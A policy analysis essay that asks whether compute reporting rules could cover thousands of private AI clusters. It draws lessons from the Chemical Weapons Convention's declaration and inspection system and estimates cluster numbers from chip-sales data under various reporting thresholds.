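# Can compute reporting rules reach thousands of dispersed private AI clusters?

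## Private AI clusters and the treaty that inspects chemical plants

A compute reporting rule is a legal duty to tell a public authority about a large group of AI chips or about a training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data. Governments and researchers took up the idea because the most capable AI systems need a great deal of hardware, which officials can count more easily than they can trace software. Most proposals focus on the largest cloud companies, but many AI chips are in the machine rooms of companies and universities, in halls that smaller operators rent, and in hospitals and public laboratories.

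A rule for those owners would cover a large, scattered group, many of whom have never dealt with an AI regulator. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 1997 and now with 193 member states, is a working example of such a system. It requires ordinary chemical firms to report what they make and to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague.

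### Clusters and their owners

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once. Each of these is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Newer chips are faster, so analysts often convert a mixed collection of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

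A cluster is a group of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job. Its size is measured in FLOP/s and the work that goes into a training run in FLOP, and reporting rules use both units. A cluster of 1,000 H100s runs at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Thirty days at full speed would come to roughly 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though real jobs get only part of that. Such a cluster fits in one large room, with 125 standard eight-chip servers drawing a megawatt or two. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) defines a cluster more loosely, as any computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. It adds that AI clusters are usually in one place, because communication over distance wastes time.

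Hyperscalers are the few companies that run very large cloud data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) names nine: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta, Apple, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. A private cluster is one that any other organisation runs, either on its own premises or in a rented hall where a landlord supplies space, power and cooling. "Private" here means only that a hyperscaler does not run the cluster, so a government laboratory's machines count too. Drug companies, banks, carmakers, universities and hospitals run private clusters for their own staff, and smaller cloud firms run them for paying customers. Government programmes in the United States and Europe now provide large-scale public computing as well, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

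Heim and colleagues explain that AI developers often rent computing because a large installation has a high upfront cost and big operators enjoy economies of scale. An organisation that keeps its chips busy day and night may pay less over a few years by owning them. There are also other reasons to own. A hospital may prefer to keep patient records on site, a laboratory may produce more data than it can cheaply send away, and a university may have a grant that covers equipment but not a monthly cloud bill. Many organisations use their own machines for steady work and cloud machines for peaks, an arrangement called a hybrid cluster.

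### Why regulators look at chips, and why the cloud is easier

Developing an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy once it is out. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a better point for regulation for four reasons. Large-scale training is detectable, since it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. They are quantifiable, because one can count them and look up their specifications. Their supply chain is also very concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

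These properties hold unevenly for private clusters. A chip in a hospital basement is as easy to count as one at Microsoft, and it came from the same factory. Small clusters are harder to detect, though, because they have fewer visible signs. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, which is a small number to monitor. A building that houses a cluster drawing one or two megawatts looks from outside like any other commercial building with a good electricity connection.

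Excludability matters most for the difference between cloud and private machines. In the cloud, the company that holds the chips is separate from the customer who uses them, so it can keep records on that customer. Heim and colleagues base their whole proposal on that separation. They argue that cloud firms can secure the systems they host, record use, verify what customers tell the authorities, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments by checking identities and keeping transaction or passenger records. For billing, cloud firms already collect much of the information a regulator would need, such as which chips a customer used and for how long. A regulator that deals with a handful of these firms learns something about every large customer they have.

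An owner who trains on its own machines has no such third party. The regulator must find the owner, then either trust its report or inspect the machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud metadata and billing records as usable today, but notes that they do not cover computers on an owner's premises and that nobody adds them up across providers. The second gap affects hybrid clusters, where each cloud firm sees only its own share of the work and only the owner has records of its own machines.

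Practice so far offers little guidance. A US federal order issued in October 2023 required reports from developers with large training runs and cloud firms with very large clusters, but the new administration revoked it in January 2025. In Ansari's view, the order showed that governments can administer compute reporting, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if someone wanted to cheat. Ansari also finds that the EU, the UK and the United States have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

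Such a system may not need to cover small owners. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, and concentrate on the industrial scale. A rule therefore needs a declaration threshold, the size above which an owner must report a site. It may also need an inspection threshold, often higher, above which inspectors may visit a declared site. Private clusters will fall on both sides of any declaration threshold. Some of those above it will be undeclared sites, which their owners fail to report through ignorance, error or concealment.

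### How the chemical treaty watches industry

The CWC bans chemical weapons. Many of the chemicals needed to make them also go into plastics, pesticides and medicines, so the treaty also sets up a system for checking that civilian industry is not used to make weapons. Firms report to a national authority in their own government, and the government declares their sites to the OPCW. The OPCW then selects some of these sites and sends inspectors to check that the declarations are correct.

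According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the UK's national authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, including companies and universities, which file through a secure online database. A 1996 British statute requires them to answer and to admit OPCW inspectors. The government must send the OPCW its declaration on each year's activities within 90 days of the year's end, and it files separate forecasts for the more sensitive chemicals. In 2025 the UK received five inspections, three at ordinary chemical producers and two at the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

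The British authority also collects data from organisations whose quantities fall below the treaty's declaration thresholds, 253 of them in 2025. It sends their data to The Hague only as part of a national total. A cluster rule could use the same arrangement, so that small owners are identified only to their own government.

How closely the OPCW watches a plant depends on what the plant makes. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called Schedules, using criteria set out in the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could be used in weapons but have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers potential weapons chemicals that industry produces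 in bulk.

Everything else falls into a residual class, the "other chemical production facility" or OCPF. This is an ordinary plant that makes unlisted organic chemicals (nearly any compound of carbon qualifies) in more than a set tonnage a year. The treaty covers such plants because their equipment might be capable of making something worse. They are by far the largest group, as the figures in the annual report of the OPCW (2025) for the end of 2024 make plain:

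| Class of site | Sites that states must declare | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 |

The sites are in 80 states, and 84% of them are OCPFs. During the year, inspectors visited about one in 32 of the OCPFs open to inspection, compared with 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 sites. The first two columns differ because some declared sites fall below the inspection threshold. The gap is widest in Schedule 2, where half of the declared sites are too small for a visit. The OPCW selects OCPFs for inspection partly by a score that ranks each plant's relevance.

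The treaty also allows challenge inspections, which can reach undeclared sites. Any member state can demand a short-notice visit to any place in another member state, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop it. No state had requested one by October 2025. Any assurance the treaty gives about industry has therefore come from declarations and routine visits. The OPCW had made 4,891 of these visits by the end of August 2025.

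### How far the comparison holds

Of the sites the CWC covers, OCPFs most resemble AI clusters. They are dual-use, meaning the same equipment can serve harmless and harmful ends, and nearly all of them are harmless. They are numerous, many are small, and most belong to companies that guard their processes from competitors. The CWC shows that governments can collect reports from such sites every year and that firms will admit foreign inspectors. Sastry and colleagues mention the treaty as an existing case of regulating the inputs to a dangerous technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the models for a worldwide scheme that could halt dangerous training runs.

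The two fields have begun to share a method. Cloud firms call their checks on who their customers are "know your customer", a phrase from banking. In December 2026 the OPCW published know-your-customer guidelines for chemical suppliers, as Indian Chemical News reported in *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). Buyers can divert a chemical after a legal purchase, and the guidelines are meant to help sellers spot suspicious orders. After nearly three decades of declarations and site visits, the OPCW evidently still needs help from sellers. A regulator of private clusters, with no cloud company to ask, would probably want the same help from chip dealers.

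*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, examines the comparison using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an institution about ten times as often as two-state treaties did. The paper concludes that an AI treaty among many countries would need its own inspectorate, and proposes an organisation modelled on the OPCW. It also names three places where the analogy fails.

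The first objection concerns purpose. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it knows what it is for, whereas the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This objection is serious for any rule about what people do with their clusters. It has less force against a rule that only asks owners to report a cluster's size, because an inspector can check the number of chips without knowing what they are used for. The OPCW's visits to industry similarly aim to check whether the declaration is accurate. Even so, an OPCW inspector at an ordinary plant has the advantage of a list of forbidden substances to look for, and no equivalent list exists for computations.

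Staffing is the second difficulty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years' service, and already loses experience as a result. The difficulty depends on the task. Judging whether a training run is dangerous may well require a senior AI engineer, but a data-centre technician, who earns far less, can count servers and trace network cables.

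Third, AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons have changed so little that the CWC's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work. A reporting rule's threshold would become outdated first, because a cluster that counts as large one year may be common a few years later, while a chemical plant's annual tonnage does not rise in that way.

The organisation the Uppsala group envisions would also depart from the OPCW's sequence of declaration followed by visit. It would mainly monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud use continuously, and visit sites to follow up anomalies. That suits giant data centres, but a private cluster of a thousand chips would hardly register in grid data and would not appear in cloud data at all. For small owners, the OPCW's sequence still looks more promising.

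Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, raises a different doubt, about enforcement. The OPCW can suspend a member's privileges, but stronger measures depend on the UN Security Council and individual states. Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council after the OPCW had found Syria in violation. Enforcement is weak between governments, but when a company hides a plant from a government that wants to find it, ordinary courts and fines apply. A single country could adopt this domestic part of the system for clusters without a treaty. However, a company's duty to report to its government does little if that government wants the cluster hidden.

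Daley (2026) examines secrecy in *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach about AI. Daley borrows a contrast between missiles and biotechnology from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so one state can monitor another's from a distance. A fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon, and the building around it is full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons, so an inspection reveals far more than the inspector needs to know. Daley places frontier compute uneasily between the two. A training cluster of thousands of chips is easier to monitor because it is a physical installation that needs power, cooling and scarce parts. But the same machines may also serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes, and a monitor who studies their use closely enough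 to verify a limit may learn how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. Daley suggests designing the checks to separate the answer from all other information, and letting the inspected party verify what left the building. Whether that can work against a determined state is, in Daley's words, "conjecture".

Daley has in mind a pact between the United States and China, and very large training runs. Smaller private clusters are probably more like the fermenter. They have little of the visible infrastructure but still have mixed uses. A university's machines may run a climate model in the morning and train a language model overnight, and they may also hold a colleague's unpublished data. But the inspector of a private cluster usually needs to know less. Counting the chips and checking how they connect would settle whether the owner should have reported, without access to the work itself.

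## Estimating how many private clusters exist

Whoever drafts a reporting rule first has to estimate how many private clusters exist. Inspectors can easily count the chips in a machine room, but only once they know the room exists. The authority can use the estimate to plan for the number of declarations and the staff it will need, and later compare it with the register. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't provide a ready-made method for making this estimate. The OPCW's total of 5,502 sites includes only those that governments declared, so it can't be used to work out how many they left out.

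An estimate of the number of private clusters can start with chip sales, because few companies design AI chips and most of them publish their revenue. One then subtracts the hyperscalers' chips and divides the remainder by an assumed cluster size, though the uncertainty grows with each step.

### From chips sold to chips in private hands

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, is a good public source on sales. Epoch estimates sales mainly from the chip designers' revenue and the average price of each chip, and it checks the Nvidia figures against shipment totals that Nvidia has released. It compares chips by their 8-bit rather than 16-bit performance, which in most cases hardly changes the ratio between them. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. The database covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it excludes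 university clusters built from gaming cards. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, but expects this to make little difference because most of the stock is new.

By the end of 2025 the five designers had sold chips totaling roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, since new chips take weeks or months to install. About 16 million were in operation if installation lags sales by one quarter, or about 12 million if it lags by two.

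Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total. Owners other than these five companies held the remaining 29%, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents.

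The 29% is a remainder that nobody measured directly. Nvidia reported to investors that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI divides that share among the five using analysts' estimates and the companies' own capital spending. It also credits Google and Amazon with the chips they design, which is why the five hold 71% of all computing power but account for only about half of Nvidia's sales. Epoch puts the rest in a category called "Other", apart from a few owners it estimates separately. Most of "Other" is Nvidia hardware, so Nvidia's sales records would cover most of the private clusters a rule is meant to reach.

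A small error in the hyperscalers' share produces a proportionally larger error in the private total. An Epoch AI newsletter put that share at about two-thirds. Using that figure instead of 71% would raise the private total from 5.8 million to about 6.7 million, an increase of 15%.

The remainder also includes owners that most people would not call private. Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the world total, or about a million H100-equivalents. Heim and colleagues count three of them (ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent) as hyperscalers, along with Apple, which is also outside Epoch's five. The remainder also includes xAI, now owned by SpaceX, whose two Colossus sites in Memphis held around 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly a tenth of the private total. Those sites are among the largest in the world, but they count as private clusters because xAI is not a hyperscaler.

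The rest belongs to a mixed population that Epoch AI describes without being able to divide it up:

- Smaller cloud firms that specialise in AI, often called neoclouds, are probably the most important group. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. Others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and there are "at least dozens more".
- "Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's name for projects that governments outside the United States support. They made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Companies own most of them, so they overlap with the neoclouds.
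- Some businesses buy their own machines for control or data privacy.
- Research organisations, such as the US national laboratories, run large clusters for science as well as AI.

Epoch doesn't report how many clusters any of these groups has, or give separate chip totals for businesses or universities. A regulator can't use these figures to find out how many hospitals or drug companies own a few hundred chips.

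Epoch's 5% for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips, but the world total counts chips when the designers sell them, so the 5.8 million probably includes smuggled chips under "Other" instead of China. Epoch cites a highly uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. That is a tiny share of the world total, but it would fill 250 clusters of 400 chips, and their owners would have good reason not to declare them.

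### Counting the clusters themselves

The other approach is to look for clusters one at a time. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic public attempt in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. They ran automated web searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and added searches country by country. They used a language model to extract about 2,500 possible systems from more than 20,000 web pages, then checked them by hand. They also drew on existing lists, including the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily.

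The result was 825 entries. The researchers set aside 113 systems that were only planned, 99 that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might span several sites, and 15 that were too doubtful. That left 470 for analysis.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputers, but they based that range on computing power, chips and training runs, so it does not give the share of sites. Coverage was also uneven. They found 20% to 37% of all the H100-type chips that Nvidia had made, less than 4% of Google's chips, about 43% of Meta's reported chips and none of Apple's. They could match only about half of even the 25 largest known training runs to a system in the dataset.

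Dividing 470 by 15% gives about 3,100, but that is not a reliable estimate of how many AI supercomputers exist. Companies publicise their biggest machines and keep quiet about the smaller ones, so the missing systems are probably smaller on average and more numerous than the division suggests. The size limit, set at 1% of the leading system, also rose from about 35 H100-equivalents in 2019 to 2,000 by March 2025, so the 470 include old machines that would be far too small to qualify now.

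The method is weakest for private clusters. Pilz and colleagues think they cover government systems much better than industry systems, because governments are more open about their projects. An insurance company that installs 300 chips has no reason to announce them. Owners also stop volunteering information when disclosure starts to harm them. Chinese owners, for example, stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022, after several earlier announcements had led to US sanctions.

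Epoch AI has since taken on the dataset, and it also tracks the largest data centres. It says it finds them through news, company announcements and other databases, then studies satellite images and building permits. In September 2026 this covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at only 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The collection now lists 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, an average of 157 megawatts each. These sites don't correspond exactly to clusters, because Epoch AI groups buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. A private cluster of a thousand H100s is about a hundredth of the average size, so a collection built this way will rarely include one.

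A few smaller clusters have published chip counts. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* lists 1,456 H100s at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and 320 at ASPIRE 2A+ in Singapore. Yotta, an Indian cloud firm, had 8,192 in operation, according to a November 2025 securities filing. An upgrade to the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, with 1,328 H100s in 166 servers, was still being installed in summer 2026. These numbers come from the operators or their funders and are the closest available to a measured count, but they cover only owners who chose to publish or were legally required to.

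Commercial databases may hold more data. Research firms sell trackers of chip shipments and data centres, and Epoch uses some of their published work, such as Omdia's estimate that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024. Pilz and colleagues note that such firms usually do not disclose their methods or sources. A regulator could buy the data but would struggle to defend a rule publicly using figures that outsiders cannot check.

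### Dividing the chips into clusters

No census of private clusters exists, but an authority can calculate the largest number of sites that a reporting threshold could cover by dividing the 5.8 million H100-equivalents outside the five hyperscalers by that threshold. Three possible thresholds are 16, 400 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, which correspond to two, 50 and 1,250 eight-chip H100 servers.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Upper bound on private clusters | Upper bound if 90% of the computing power is in clusters of 2,000 or more |
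|---|---|---|
| 16 | 362,500 | about 38,900 |
| 400 | 14,500 | about 4,100 |
| 10,000 | 580 | about 520 |

The middle column is an upper bound because each cluster uses at least 400 of the available chips. There cannot be more than 14,500 clusters, and there would be that many only if every private owner had exactly 400 chips. Owners actually hold very unequal amounts. Dividing the 550,000 H100-equivalents at the two Colossus sites by 400 gives 1,375 clusters that don't exist. At the other end, some chips are in single servers that are too small to count.

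The right-hand column uses what little is known about the distribution. Pilz and colleagues expect the vast majority of AI chips to be in systems that meet their definition, which by March 2025 meant at least 2,000 H100-equivalents. If "vast majority" means 90%, 5.22 million are in clusters of 2,000 or more, so there can be at most 2,610 of those clusters. The remaining 580,000 could form at most 36,250 clusters of 16, or 1,450 clusters of 400. Adding the 2,610 large clusters to each total gives the figures in the table.

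The 90% figure is an assumption. Pilz and colleagues were writing about all chips, including the hyperscalers', and private owners probably have a larger share of theirs in small groups. At 70%, the bound for clusters of 400 rises only to about 6,400, but the bound for clusters of 16 nearly triples, to about 110,800. So the lower the threshold, the more the answer depends on how many chips are in small clusters, which nobody has measured.

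The numbers are less alarming than "thousands of dispersed clusters" may sound when compared with the 5,502 sites that governments have declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover about a tenth as many sites worldwide, and a threshold of 400 would probably cover about as many as the CWC or fewer. A threshold of 16 could cover tens of thousands of owners, and it would cover clusters with fewer chips as chips improve. Epoch rates Google's TPUv7 chip at about 2.3 H100s, so a single server with eight chips of that speed would already exceed the threshold, at about 18 H100-equivalents.

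All of these figures are for the end of 2025 and are quickly going out of date. The world's AI computing power grew 2.6 times in a year, according to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the total would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. If the 29% share stayed the same, the upper bound at 400 would rise from 14,500 to 37,700. The real number of sites should grow more slowly, because some of the new chips go into rooms that already have a cluster.

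### From the world to one country

A national authority needs a national figure, and the data at that level are thinner. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These location shares cannot simply be multiplied by the 71% and 29% ownership shares, because American hyperscalers also build abroad.

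As a first guess, an official might apply the global private share of computing power to their own country. A country with 1% of the world's computing power would have 200,000 H100-equivalents, of which 58,000 would be in private hands. That is enough for at most 145 clusters of 400 H100-equivalents or 3,625 clusters of 16. The British chemical authority already deals with about 350 organisations a year, so a similar office could easily handle a threshold of 400. The private share may well be higher in countries with large sovereign AI projects, since those mostly belong to companies other than the hyperscalers.

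### What the estimate is for

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking what owners declare from making sure that nobody has an undeclared data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. An independent estimate of how many clusters exist is useful mainly for the second task. If 80 owners in the example country register in the first year, the authority cannot tell from that number whether nearly everyone has complied or half the owners have never heard of the rule.

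Comparing chips works better than comparing sites because the chip total is better known. If the true private total is within a factor of 1.5 of 58,000, which is optimistic for a single country, it lies between about 39,000 and 87,000. A register that lists 45,000 chips could then be complete or missing almost half, and the estimate isn't precise enough to show which. But a register that lists 15,000 is missing at least three-fifths, and the authority should start looking for the rest.

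Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report their largest systems and the total extent of their infrastructure. Such reports would improve the estimates, but an authority that relied only on the register could not tell how many clusters were missing from it. It would also need independent data, such as sales or customs records.

The comparison also depends on the threshold. If the rule starts at 16 chips, nearly every private chip should be in the register, so a large shortfall is a warning that some owners have not reported. If it starts at 10,000, most of the shortfall may be smaller clusters that nobody had to declare. A higher threshold therefore gives the authority fewer owners to deal with, but makes it harder to tell whether they have all reported. Collecting data from owners below the threshold, as the British chemical authority does with organisations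 below the treaty's thresholds, would show how much of the shortfall is legitimate.

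## Setting the size at which a cluster must be declared

A reporting rule could cover a few hundred private clusters worldwide or tens of thousands, depending on its threshold. Its drafters must choose the threshold, its unit, and a way to add up machines that one owner keeps in several places. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) had to make the same choices for chemical plants. For most chemicals, they set one quantity at which a site must be declared and a higher one at which it is also subject to inspection.

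### Two quantities for each chemical

The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, a guide for national authorities, lists the quantities of chemicals that trigger a declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification sets the quantities that trigger an inspection. Both are measured per calendar year. Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals in part A and ingredients of chemical weapons in part B. The strictest limit applies to BZ, an incapacitating agent in part A.

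| Chemical | Declare above | Inspect above | Mixtures exempt at |
|---|---|---|---|
| BZ (Schedule 2A) | 1 kg | 10 kg | 1% or less |
| Other Schedule 2A chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 1% or less |
| Schedule 2B chemicals | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 30% or less |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 30% or less |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, all together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | no exemption |
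| One unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | no exemption |

The last two rows define OCPFs. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so plants that handle those elements must declare at a lower tonnage.

Under Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, which is why only 229 of the 457 declarable sites are open to inspection. For other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals triggers both declaration and inspection, so only 176 of the 4,617 declarable sites fall outside inspection.

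A cluster rule could set its declaration threshold below its inspection threshold, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for some chemicals. An owner only has to fill in a form to declare a cluster, while an inspection takes days of staff time on both sides. The authority would then know who is just under the inspection threshold without visiting them. But the rule could not grade clusters by danger the way the treaty grades chemicals. The treaty's declaration threshold for BZ is 200,000 times lower than the one for ordinary organic chemicals, whereas an H100 is the same chip whatever its owner does with it.

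The exemptions for mixtures exclude sites that handle a listed chemical only in dilute form. For Schedule 2A chemicals, a site also need not declare a mixture containing between 1% and 10% of the chemical if the yearly amount stays below the inspection quantity. When a mixture is not exempt, only the listed chemical in it counts, so 12 tonnes of a 65% solution is recorded as 7.8 tonnes. Drafters of compute rules can similarly exclude chips that exchange data too slowly to be of much use for one large job, by requiring a minimum speed for the links between them.

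Such limits work only if everyone uses the same ones. The treaty has no mixture exemption for unlisted organic chemicals, but the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) apply one at 5%. For listed chemicals, the OPCW names differing mixture limits as one reason why one state's reported exports often don't match another's reported imports. If two countries used different network speeds to define a cluster, they would have the same trouble with a firm that has machines in both.

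The chemical thresholds for OCPFs are also based on a plant's actual production rather than its capacity. A plant able to make 10,000 tonnes a year that made only 150 has nothing to declare. A cluster threshold is based on capacity, so the owner would have to declare a cluster even if it sat idle all year. The closest equivalent to a chemical tonnage is a threshold on training runs, which counts the FLOP actually used.

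### The American proposal and its fate

The United States came close to a permanent duty to report clusters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls the compute threshold in President Biden's October 2023 order the first real-world example of one. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, sent selected companies a mandatory survey. In September BIS proposed making the survey a standing requirement in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024).

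The rule was triggered either by a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or by acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second between machines. The machines had to be "transitively connected" but could be in different buildings. If machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster.

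Almost anyone in the country could have come under the rule. The definition covered citizens, permanent residents, companies and their foreign branches, and gave academic institutions and research centres as examples of organised groups that might count. They would have had to email BIS every quarter, by the 15th of April, July, October and January, and list anything they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and they would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any follow-up.

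An owner with nothing more to report would still have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters, so a single report would have led to at least eight filings over two years. These confirmations address a problem the OPCW has had for years, though they may look burdensome. When a Schedule 2 or 3 plant that appeared in last year's declaration is missing from this year's, the OPCW cannot tell whether production fell below the threshold or someone forgot to declare the plant. It therefore urges governments to list such plants, but cannot require them to.

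The rule would have affected very few owners. The law firm WSGR reported in a September 2024 alert that the department expected between zero and 15 companies to meet the criteria, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The rule would also reach few private clusters, since even if all 5.8 million H100-equivalents in private hands were in clusters exactly at the threshold, there would be only 57 such clusters in the world.

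The questions would also have suited only the largest developers. Most concerned who held an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces), how the developer protected them, and what safety testing had found. WSGR's list also includes computing hardware and plans to buy clusters, but a university that uses its machines to model protein folding and the weather would have had little to say on the rest. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, starting at 10²³ operations. That is the closest the American scheme came to the treaty's practice of setting lower limits for more dangerous things.

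Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) records that BIS asked for comments on whether quarterly reports were the right frequency, how to store sensitive answers, and whether to update the thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, objected to the thresholds in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. It argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk, since a model that took a lot of it may be harmless and an efficient one dangerous. It wanted reporting to depend on what models can do, with thresholds that change as AI does. It also warned that volunteers on open-source projects could not easily report who possesses a model, because ownership is often unclear.

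These objections to a threshold for models are reasonable, but they matter less for clusters, because a cluster has no capabilities to test until somebody trains a model on it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that computing power is an imperfect sign of danger and concludes that a threshold should serve as a filter that prompts a closer look, which is all that a duty to report a cluster's size does.

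The proposal never became a final rule, but the objections were not what stopped it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order, which the proposal had cited as one of its legal authorities. A month earlier, five senators led by Mitt Romney had used the same figure of 10²⁰ operations per second in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill required the machines to be in one place and mentioned links over 100 gigabits per second, a third of the speed in the BIS text. It lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

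American lawmakers returned to data centres in 2026, but mostly out of concern for electricity and water:

- Senator Durbin's bill of March, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would require yearly reports on each data centre with a peak demand of 25 megawatts or more. Operators that negligently failed to report to the federal government would pay $20,000 a day.
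- Senator Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on the same day. It would halt construction and have the Energy Department publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, with power to inspect and to issue subpoenas. The main size limit is 20 megawatts, combined with dense server racks or liquid cooling.
- Senator Warner's bill of July, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), would require operators to submit data on electricity and water.
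- A House bill from Representatives Barragán and Beyer would have AI data centres above 50 megawatts report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

Other bills concern models. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes one that would create a public registry of the most capable models, known as frontier models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their September 2026 bill, describes a new federal agency that would monitor frontier systems at every stage. The summary gives no cluster size. None of these measures would show the government how many AI chips a private owner has.

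### The thresholds on one scale

The EU already has a reporting rule that covers much smaller sites, though it is also about energy. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy and water use each year, but not all of them do. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 49 servers, or about 390 chips, can draw about 500 kilowatts.

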